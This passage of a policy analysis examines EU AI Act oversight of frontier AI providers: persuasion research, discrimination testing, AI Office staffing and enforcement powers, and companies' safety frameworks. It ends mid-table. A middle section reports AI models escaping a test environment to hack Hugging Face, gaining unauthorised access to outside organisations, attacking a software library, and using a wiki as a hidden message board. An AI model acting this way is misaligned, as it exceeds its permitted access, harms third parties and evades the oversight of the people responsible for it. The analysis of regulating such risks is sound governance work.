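Harmful manipulation is a useful test of the middle position because it is on the specified list but resembles the harms to civic discourse that platforms assessed poorly. The Code's definition requires the distortion to be strategic, and gives special weight to long conversations and to influence that people can't detect. It therefore leaves out some risks to democracy, such as a chatbot mistakenly giving thousands of voters the wrong polling date.

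Researchers can measure persuasion quite precisely. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters, including world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a control conversation, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

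These are better data than any platform published on civic discourse, and other studies show that such tests can compare models and safeguards. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models were instructed to argue for or against conspiracy theories. They could do both, but an instruction to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. A provider could report this kind of comparison, with and without a safeguard. But a propagandist would leave out the accuracy instruction, so the more relevant result is that one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies.

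Relating these effects to the risk in the Code is harder. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

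The difference could change a provider's conclusion. Suppose a chatbot favoured one side before a referendum and reached a tenth of the voters. If it moved those voters by 1 point, the overall vote would shift by 0.1 points, which would almost never change the result. If it moved them by 21 points, the shift would be 2.1 points, enough to decide a close referendum. A provider could therefore justify a rating of "low" by accurately reporting one experiment, or "critical" by accurately reporting the other.

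Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla think survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Their hidden condition is also closer to the Code's concern with influence that people can't detect. But their chatbot waited for the subject to arise, and a determined campaign could raise it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. They also found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted participants again, a median of ten months later.

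Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes from the lack of visible cases that the AI persuasion seen in studies doesn't carry over to the real world. The lack of cases is some evidence for this, but covert campaigns try to avoid being noticed.

Persuasion isn't always harmful. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A model that scores highly on persuasion may be good at presenting accurate evidence. Providers could partly separate the two by checking whether the model's claims are accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues did so and found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants largely couldn't tell them apart.

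Hugging Face was therefore partly right about context. Models differ in persuasiveness, so testing the model itself has some value, but how someone uses it can matter more. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared.

Time is also an obstacle. An eight-week experiment takes about 40 working days, twice the period the Code gives as appropriate for most evaluations, and a ten-month follow-up could outlast the model's time on the market. Providers are likely to rely instead on published research on earlier models. Several could cite the same studies in nearly the same words, which would make claim (a), about reused wording, true even of a specified risk.

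### How a provider could dismiss discrimination in a paragraph

Large-scale discrimination is easier to test for than manipulation in at least one respect. A tester can give a model the same job application thousands of times, changing only the applicant's name, and count how often it recommends an interview for each name. The result would apply to one kind of job in one language, and the provider may not know how employers will use the model. But it would still be a real finding, and the test would cost much less than an experiment on thousands of people.

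The Code does not clearly oblige a provider to run the test. A provider could put discrimination on its initial list, as Appendix 1.1 requires, and note that the Code treats discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. To decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it would then turn to the published research, which Hacker and colleagues describe as mixed. Some studies suggest that larger models trained on human or AI feedback show less explicit bias, while others find that implicit bias increases with model size in the GPT and Llama families. One large study found that bias depends heavily on the model and the context.

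The provider could write that it had considered discrimination, that research shows no consistent increase in bias as models become more capable, and that it therefore did not identify a systemic risk. Every statement might be true, but the provider would have ended its assessment of discrimination without a scenario, a test, an estimate or an outside evaluator. It could reuse the paragraph for its next model. The paragraph would describe a process, give a conclusion without test results and leave the release unchanged. All four claims of the forecast would then be true of this part of the report, even if the chapter on biological weapons were excellent.

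Hacker and colleagues would reject the provider's conclusion. They argue that people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more, so a subtle bias can do more damage even if it is no more common. For instance, a newer model that unfairly rejects 1% of ten million job applications harms 100,000 people, five times as many as an older model that unfairly rejects 2% of one million. They add that bias in hiring and lending distorts markets, which would meet the Union market condition on either reading.

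The provider's best answer is that the newer model did more harm because it was more popular, and that popularity isn't a capability. The Act's definition mentions reach as one way a risk can affect the market. It separately requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. However, under the Code's recitals, signatories should resolve doubts about its list of risks in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm. That makes it harder to dismiss discrimination merely because the research is mixed.

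If a provider leaves discrimination out of its assessment, the AI Office can respond in two ways. It can ask for a record of the key decisions in the assessment, which should include that omission. It can also send providers information that they must consider when they identify risks, such as evidence that newer models treat job applicants less fairly than older ones. But the Office would first need that evidence, so it or outside researchers would have to run the tests that the provider had avoided.

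## Fewer regulated firms and early contact with the AI Office

A vague duty does less damage if a competent official reads every report and sends the poor ones back. Two replies to the forecast rely on this. The first is that the AI Act's systemic-risk rules cover fewer firms than the DSA's, so the regulator has more time for each. The second is that the AI Office works with providers early, before weak reports become normal. Whether either reply holds depends on how many reports arrive, how many people can check them, and what those people can do about a bad one.

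### How many firms

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site. The first DSA round covered nineteen services, but these belonged to thirteen organisations, which is within that range. Google had five services (Search, YouTube, Maps, Play and Shopping), Meta had two (Facebook and Instagram), and Microsoft had two (Bing and LinkedIn). Ten other organisations had one each: Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Booking.com, ByteDance (TikTok), Pinterest, Snap, the Wikimedia Foundation, X and Zalando.

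That makes thirteen organisations, which is within the chairs' own range. If the AI Act covers five providers, the AI Office deals with well under half as many firms as the DSA team did in 2023. If it covers fifteen, the Office deals with slightly more. The "fewer firms" reply is therefore weak as a claim about firms, because thirteen was already a small number and those firms still produced the reports that critics found vague and short on evidence.

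A stronger reply is that AI providers are more alike than the firms that first reported under the Digital Services Act. In 2023 the Commission received assessments of a mapping service, an encyclopaedia, a clothes shop and several social networks, and they used different rating scales. The AI Office receives reports on models that do much the same things, and the Code gives every signatory the same list of what to include. If nine providers explain how they tried to bring out a model's full abilities and a tenth doesn't, the AI Office can easily spot the omission.

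The number of firms could also rise. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computation threshold within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest a model's inclusion, using measures of capability as well as computation, and stating publicly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. The threshold hadn't changed by late July 2026.

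These remedies would save officials time, but only by removing models from the rules, including older ones that many people still use.

### How many models

Platforms report once a year on each service, but AI providers report on their models as they release them, so the AI Office's workload depends more on the number of releases than on the number of firms.

In 2026, for example, Anthropic had five rounds of releases in about eight months. It introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and had added Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 by late November. Some of these releases may not have required a full new report, for instance if the company gave a model only to selected organisations outside the EU market. Anthropic may also release models more often than most providers.

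If, more cautiously, we assume that ten providers each release five reportable models a year, the AI Office would receive 50 new reports annually. That is more than twice the nineteen in the first DSA round, even though fewer firms would be reporting. The AI Office would also receive updates every six months for the most capable models.

The timing of Model Reports also makes them harder to review. The first platforms all finished their assessments by the end of the same summer, and their services were still running a year later. Model Reports arrive whenever a provider launches a model. Less than two months separated Opus 5.5 from Mythos 5.2, so an official who took ten weeks to check the report on Opus 5.5 would have been commenting on a model that its maker had already surpassed. The comments could still improve the next report, because a provider applies the same Framework to all its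 models and reuses many of its methods. The AI Office may therefore do better to supervise a provider's methods over time than to try to clear each model.

### How many officials

Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, from the end of July 2026, gives a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a New York Times investigation in September put the safety unit at about 40.

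The Code's chairs asked for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the Act. The safety unit has about 40% of the staff they requested for it. The table divides both numbers by the workloads discussed above.

| Workload | With 40 staff | With 100 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 providers | 8 per provider | 20 per provider |
| 15 providers | 2.7 per provider | 6.7 per provider |
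| 50 new models a year | 0.8 per model | 2 per model |
| 300 new models a year | 0.13 per model | 0.33 per model |

The last row is a stress test, since by "hundreds" the chairs were referring to the total number of models above the threshold, not the number added each year.

At 220 working days a year, 0.8 of a person comes to about 176 days per model, but the unit also has to follow up incidents, run its own evaluations, write guidance and prepare reviews of the Code. If its staff spent a third of their time on Model Reports, each report would get about 59 working days in the 50-model case and about 10 in the 300-model case. For comparison, METR had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 to study a single question, and called the result preliminary. A careful reading and a few independent checks would fit in 59 days, but ten days would leave little time for the checks.

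These are averages, and officials would sensibly spend more time on the most capable models. The current staff could probably examine five leading providers closely, but not fifteen.

The AI Office is growing, but the figures suggest that most of the growth is outside the safety unit. An older European Commission page lists more than 125 staff, and Forkast estimates about 165 after a recruitment round for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Fortune (2026) reported an expansion just before enforcement began. In May, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups had warned the Commission that the Office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks. Eight think tanks later asked for 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item that compares this figure with the team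 of 36.

Money is only part of the difficulty. The chairs complained of the Commission's slow recruitment and ordinary public-sector pay. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as a model because it head-hunts staff and pays technical experts well above usual government rates. The institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which describes the position in 2025. At least two AI Office staff had moved to the institute that year.

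Outside experts fill some of the gap. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. They can tell officials whether a method is sound, but most have academic jobs and can't work through 50 reports a year.

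The mix of skills matters as much as the number of staff. A team strong in cybersecurity is well placed to question a provider's tests of cyber offence, but it is less clearly equipped to judge a paragraph on discrimination or elections, where holders of the middle position expect reports to be weakest.

### What a small group can ask of its regulator

When a supervisor oversees few firms, those firms can also influence it more easily. Ten companies can agree on a common position more easily than several hundred, and each can expect senior officials to take its calls. While the experts were drafting the Code, campaigners complained that industry had privileged access to the Commission.

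Each provider also controls most of the evidence about its own models. In November 2026 a group of non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders, arguing that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

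The Commission's strongest sanctions are also harder to use against a small group. There are only a handful of leading models, nearly all of them American or Chinese, so removing one from the market would inconvenience more people than removing one of 500 interchangeable suppliers. Mistral, a French company, competes with them, but The Next Web judged that Europe had no industry-leading alternative. The New York Times found that the Commission's leaders were undecided about tougher regulation because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm. A provider that knows this has less reason to fear losing access to the European market.

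None of this shows that the AI Office has yielded to a company over any particular report. The small number of regulated firms helps officials too, because they can learn each company's habits and notice when its answers change.

### One directorate-general, two laws

The Commission enforces both laws through the same department, its directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, and Vice-President Virkkunen speaks for the Commission on both. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the AI inside very large platforms, and AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

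OpenAI now deals with both the DSA team and the AI Office, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, regards the DSA as the main framework for risks from how ChatGPT works and how people use it, including risks to elections, minors and fundamental rights, with the AI Act still needed for the underlying model. She considers the remaining gap mainly institutional and recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. If they did, officials who already had OpenAI's DSA assessment could question a weak passage on elections in its Model Report, and vice versa.

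The department's early handling of the DSA is not an encouraging precedent, because frequent formal contact with companies did not by itself correct their reports. The department had formal powers over the first nineteen services as soon as their duties began in 2023 and sent dozens of requests for information, but it gave companies no method for assessing risk. The first fine for an inadequate assessment, against Temu, came almost three years after the first assessments, and the evidence in the reports barely improved in the meantime.

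With AI, the Commission reversed the order it had followed under the DSA. Providers received a detailed Code weeks before their duties started, then had a year of discussions with the AI Office before it gained enforcement powers. This is a clear improvement on the DSA in guidance, but four months of enforcement are too few to fairly compare the Commission's willingness to reject poor assessments under the two laws.

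### The cooperative year

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the AI Office relied mainly on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses with providers how to meet the rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the office says in its published FAQ that these dialogues will continue and may intensify, and that it will use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

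In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the approach in that period "very cooperative". He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he saw the discussions firsthand, but from the companies' side.

Signatories also owed a Model Report at each launch, which gave officials a regular reason to ask questions. Platforms' assessments were yearly, whereas a provider releasing a model every two months would be in almost constant contact with officials. During the first year, however, a provider could decline to answer a question without risking a fine.

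Access to models depended heavily on providers' goodwill. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos. Anthropic also declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models.

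*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 10 September ENISA was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new powers may have helped, but they can't fully explain the testing, since Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before they took effect.

### The powers and the first formal requests

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to do four things that it could previously only ask for or threaten:

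- **Demand documents and information** under Article 91, including Model Reports and technical documentation.
- **Test a model** under Article 92, if the information is insufficient or the Scientific Panel raises an alert about systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access through a programming interface or to the source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.
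- **Order changes** under Article 93. The Office can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
- **Fine a provider** for a breach, under Article 101.

The rule on answering information requests may do the most to improve weak reports. Stan notes that a provider can be fined simply for refusing a request, and Cornelißen adds that it can also be fined for false, incomplete or misleading answers. An official may find it hard to prove that a Model Report's justification is inadequate, because the Code lets the provider decide what is "acceptable". The official can more easily ask which test result would have made the provider delay the release, and then show that it didn't answer.

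Procedure will slow the stronger measures. The rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, let companies respond in writing to preliminary findings and see the Commission's file. The Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue with the provider before ordering changes. The provider can offer commitments in that dialogue, and the Commission may make them binding. It settled part of its DSA case against AliExpress in a similar way.

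The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information", which he thought misleading, and that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions on their Article 55 duties. Accounts differ slightly on who received what. Cornelißen writes that the requests went to more than 30 providers and had two strands, one on safety and security and one on copyright and transparency. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), more than 30 providers received the copyright questions, while the security questions went to selected developers of the most advanced models.

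The security questions were fairly concrete. They covered protecting models from theft by people or other AI systems, outside evaluators' access, what the company did about those evaluators' safety recommendations, and how it monitors use after release. To answer the question about recommendations, a provider has to list what the evaluators advised and what changed, not just describe its committees. That list is evidence for or against claim (d), that assessments change no decision.

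However, Virkkunen said that the requests left out some providers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. So the firms that had talked to the Office most may have faced the fewest formal questions in August. Leaving them out was efficient if the dialogue had already produced good answers, but outsiders cannot tell whether it had or whether it was merely friendly, in which case these firms received a privilege.

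### The Hugging Face incident as a test of supervision

In July 2026, days before the AI Office gained its powers, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models. The case involved two of the Code's specified risks, loss of control and cyber offence. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

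Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained about OpenAI's case, saying "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July. One of them says in Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that both companies had told the Commission privately before the incidents became public. Both accounts can be true, since the Parliament doesn't receive what providers tell the AI Office in confidence. On this evidence, early contact worked in that the regulator heard before the public did.

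How long before is less clear. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had already seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The official's statement on 31 July covered the incidents but not what OpenAI had noticed in May. A regulator that heard about the escapes at the time could have asked why the evaluation was still running, even without the power to stop it.

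It is disputed whether OpenAI had to report to the Office. Since August 2025, Article 55 had required providers to report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). But the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) think the exemption covers this kind of testing, and the model that OpenAI mainly blamed had not been released.

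Herbosch and Bastians (2026) take the opposite view in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, arguing that OpenAI did have to report this incident, although a similar one in future might fall outside the duty. One reason to think the duty applied is that one of the two models involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. Customers already use Sol, so OpenAI can't easily describe it as an unreleased research project. If only the unreleased model had escaped, the harm to Hugging Face could have been the same, but the legal duty much weaker.

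The Code covers earlier stages of development than the Act does on this reading. Its Framework has to take account of models that a signatory is still developing, and its recitals describe risk assessment as continuous before and after release. A signatory has therefore accepted in principle that what happens during development matters. But the Code can't enlarge the law, so the AI Office would have an uncertain legal basis for fining a company over an event that the Act exempts.

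Information has flowed unevenly in two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. On 5 September, the company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said it had received an incident report, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the public confirmation.

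In the other case, researchers revealed on 11 September that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company, but OpenAI had filed no formal report, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. That isn't necessarily a breach, because the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. Still, within a few months OpenAI had given the Office a private briefing about one incident, a formal report about another and no formal report about a third.

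The regulator's response became firmer over the autumn. On 11 September, Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned possible recalls in extreme cases. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and models whose behaviour is becoming harder to monitor. Days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin, summarising the report, writes that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

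In November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. About eleven weeks passed between the officials' first public comments and the report of formal requests, which is quick by DSA standards but long enough for a provider to release another model.

### Correction or low expectations

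On the optimistic view, early contact lets officials correct a weak report while the company can still change it. A provider may admit more in a private conversation than in a document that lawyers have edited, and an official can ask a follow-up question the same week. The autumn requests support this view. The Office received documents, found them inadequate and escalated, in line with its stated policy of trying dialogue before using its powers. Companies that saw this happen to OpenAI and Anthropic have a reason to answer more fully the first time.

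On the less hopeful reading, both sides learned to expect too little during the cooperative year. Suppose a provider's first Model Report described its safety margin only as "appropriate", and officials accepted this because they had no power to demand more. The provider would use the same wording for its next model. If the Office objected a year later, the provider could fairly ask why officials had accepted the wording before. Edelman found the same pattern in American civil rights law.

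Word of how the AI Office responds to assessments spreads faster among a small group of firms. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents several providers, wrote his article to set out what providers can learn from the first requests. Through advisers like him, ten companies could learn within weeks whether the AI Office accepts or rejects vague safety margins.

The public evidence fits the hopeful reading best on security. But the Office escalated after incidents that made headlines worldwide and not, as far as outsiders know, because a Model Report was thin. Temu's case was similar in that test purchases had given the Commission physical proof that the company's assessment was wrong. Regulators find it easier to reject an assessment after something has visibly gone wrong, and a loss of control or a cyberattack is much more likely to become visible than a model that treats some job applicants worse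 than others.

The Commission's August announcement lists threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation, although the Code leaves fundamental rights off its list of specified risks. The additional Article 55 questions may also have covered these rights, because that article applies to every systemic risk. But in October Virkkunen named security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used as the topics. If the Office keeps asking mainly about those, a provider could reasonably conclude that one paragraph on discrimination is enough.

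## What AI providers have produced so far

Providers send their full Model Reports to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders have to rely on other documents. The most useful are the Frameworks, which some companies publish or summarise, and the system cards that companies publish with new models. By November 2025 at least twelve AI companies had published or announced a safety framework, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

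OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a public summary of the Framework that the Code requires, and is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Anthropic keeps two documents: a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out what the company thinks good practice should be. Google DeepMind appears to have no separate compliance document. Its main text is the *Frontier Safety Framework*, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Mistral had published no full framework by June 2026.

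California may have done more than the EU to make these documents public. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it (Stelling, Murray et al., *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The Code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office, and to publish summaries only where necessary.

### Thresholds

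ECNL faulted X for sorting its risks into tiers without saying where one tier ended and the next began. AI providers define their tiers more clearly on some risks. A model reaches Google DeepMind's highest level for automated research if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost. People could disagree about whether a model had reached that level, but they would know what to look for. OpenAI puts a model in its top tier for cyber offence if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". "Many" is imprecise, but a test could still show whether a model meets this criterion.

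Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is much vaguer. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", and Google decides what almost every important word in that definition means.

The weakest passage in OpenAI's summary is on harmful manipulation. The company calls its approach "exploratory" and warns that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but the summary contains no such tier. OpenAI says it estimates probability and severity for the other three specified risks but is still developing an approach to this one. It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing before release, which is reasonable because the effect of persuasion depends so much on context. However, the Code requires measurable tiers and an estimate of probability and severity for all four risks. OpenAI's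 full Framework may contain more, but the AI Office could start asking questions based on the public summary alone.

Google DeepMind does have a manipulation threshold, also labelled exploratory, for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". Anthropic describes a tiered system that covers all four specified risks.

None of the three treats discrimination as a risk category in its framework. Anthropic studies discrimination and election integrity, but lists that work separately from the risks in its two frameworks. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes harms on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, which a biased hiring tool would be very unlikely to cause. This is what one would expect if the middle position is right, although a Model Report could still discuss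 discrimination as part of the Code's wider search for risks.

### Biological thresholds that do not match

All three companies have a threshold for biological weapons, but each defines it differently:

| Company and threshold | Who gets the help | What the help is compared with | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
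| Google DeepMind, critical level | People with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | People with basic technical training | Textbooks or a simple web search, in its expert scoring | Making and using known weapons |

Suppose a model is better than a textbook but no better than the specialist software and databases of 2021. It could score above zero on Anthropic's expert scale and still give no meaningful help by OpenAI's definition. An official who received both results would have trouble telling whether the models differed or only the standards used to assess them.

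*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies this as a general problem. The report, whose contributors include biosecurity specialists, concludes that evaluations are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also finds that providers test mainly for ordinary public release and give less consistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, a form of deployment that can change a model's biological risk. Outsiders can see little of how companies monitor and respond to worrying findings before and after release.

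GovAI makes nine recommendations. Its priorities include a standard format for reporting how much a model helps, tests of whether safeguards withstand misuse, and a named response for each capability threshold. Some recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

This criticism differs from what reviewers said about the platforms. A provider can report many real findings that nobody can compare with a competitor's, so GovAI's study doesn't support claims (a) or (b) of the forecast. But it does give reason to doubt that a common list of contents will make poor reports easy to spot. An official can see that a provider has left out its baseline, but can't easily tell whether a favourable result came from the model or from the choice of baseline. GovAI attributes the problem partly to the discretion the EU's requirements give providers.

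### Evidence that safeguards work

The platforms' reports were weakest on whether their safeguards worked, and the AI providers' Frameworks contain little on this either. Google DeepMind says it will judge its safeguards using "a combination of threat modeling, empirical testing, and other sources of information", a description general enough to fit almost any risk at almost any company.

Google DeepMind also reuses text. The document has one section on people misusing a model and another on automated research and misalignment, which includes models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind uses the same paragraph, word for word, in both sections to assure readers that the process is designed to keep residual risk "at acceptable levels". Much of the procedure is the same for both, but a criminal trying to get round a filter is a different problem from a model trying to avoid its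 monitors, so one would expect different evidence that the safeguards had worked. This is a small example of claim (a), similar to the matching passages in Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram.

A Framework doesn't have to contain test results, which belong in system cards and Model Reports. Anthropic's system cards contain plenty of detail on biological risk, as the Mythos 5.1 example showed. Anthropic also publishes separate Risk Reports every three to six months.

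Even a frank provider would struggle to show that its biological safeguards are good enough. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, Sudarshan and Righetti (2026) write that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them between models. Platforms had less excuse for the gaps in their first Digital Services Act reports. YouTube, for example, could have discussed moderation figures it had already published.

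OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which describes how the company's practice fits the EU rules, is the least informative of the recent documents. OpenAI published it on 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. It mentions outside testers, system cards and the company's two frameworks, which "help translate responsible AI principles into practical decisions", but gives no threshold, no test result and no example of an assessment that changed a release. Its main example is OpenAI's work with European agencies to strengthen their cyber defences. It omits that month's Hugging Face breach, which Commission officials were discussing with reporters on the day OpenAI published the post.

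The public-affairs post resembles the general passages on social responsibility that took up half of the Search section in Google's first platform risk report. However, the post is not a compliance filing, and OpenAI's Model Reports may be nothing like it.

### Who decides and who gives advice

In its three-sentence account of its internal governance, Google DeepMind says that responsibilities for risk are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a sheet that compares company frameworks with the Code, summarizes Measure 8.1 in almost the same words, saying that signatories will "clearly define, assign and document" responsibilities "across all organizational levels". Google DeepMind has in effect restated the duty and said that it meets it.

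*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, says readers can't tell from the framework who makes which decisions, who could block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. It otherwise describes the new version as an improvement.

OpenAI gives somewhat more information. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, and its legal department manages updates to the document. The legal department's role fits Griffin's worry about compliance staff leading risk management, though researchers and security staff can also propose changes.

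The European Commission has since addressed this subject in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published in late October that includes a detailed checklist. It explains that a Framework must describe who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Google DeepMind's three sentences don't identify who holds any of these responsibilities. If its next version does, the EU guidance will probably be part of the reason.

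The companies' written commitments to consult outside experts can differ from their practice. OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", although the Code normally requires independent evaluators. Yet the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's latest index ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly for its varied work with outside testers. Google DeepMind also says only that it "may engage" outsiders where appropriate. Such wording leaves a company free to stop consulting outsiders, even if it consults them now. Anthropic names organisations that have tested its models, including METR and the British and American government institutes, and makes its Risk Reports subject to outside review.

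### Independent grades

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI have graded the frameworks themselves in the most detail. The group includes Henry Papadatos, who had welcomed the Code. In December 2025 they scored twelve companies' documents on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

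All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. That matters for the middle position because the Code relies on companies to search well for further risks. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

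The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company had made a commitment, not whether it kept the commitment, and they did not grade compliance with the Code. The Future of Life Institute's comparison sheets and Stelling, Yang and colleagues' *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (both 2025) compared company practice with the Code more directly, but they predate OpenAI's summary and Google DeepMind's current version.

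The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents, a company survey and evidence up to 3 June. These are some of the grades that bear on risk reports:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
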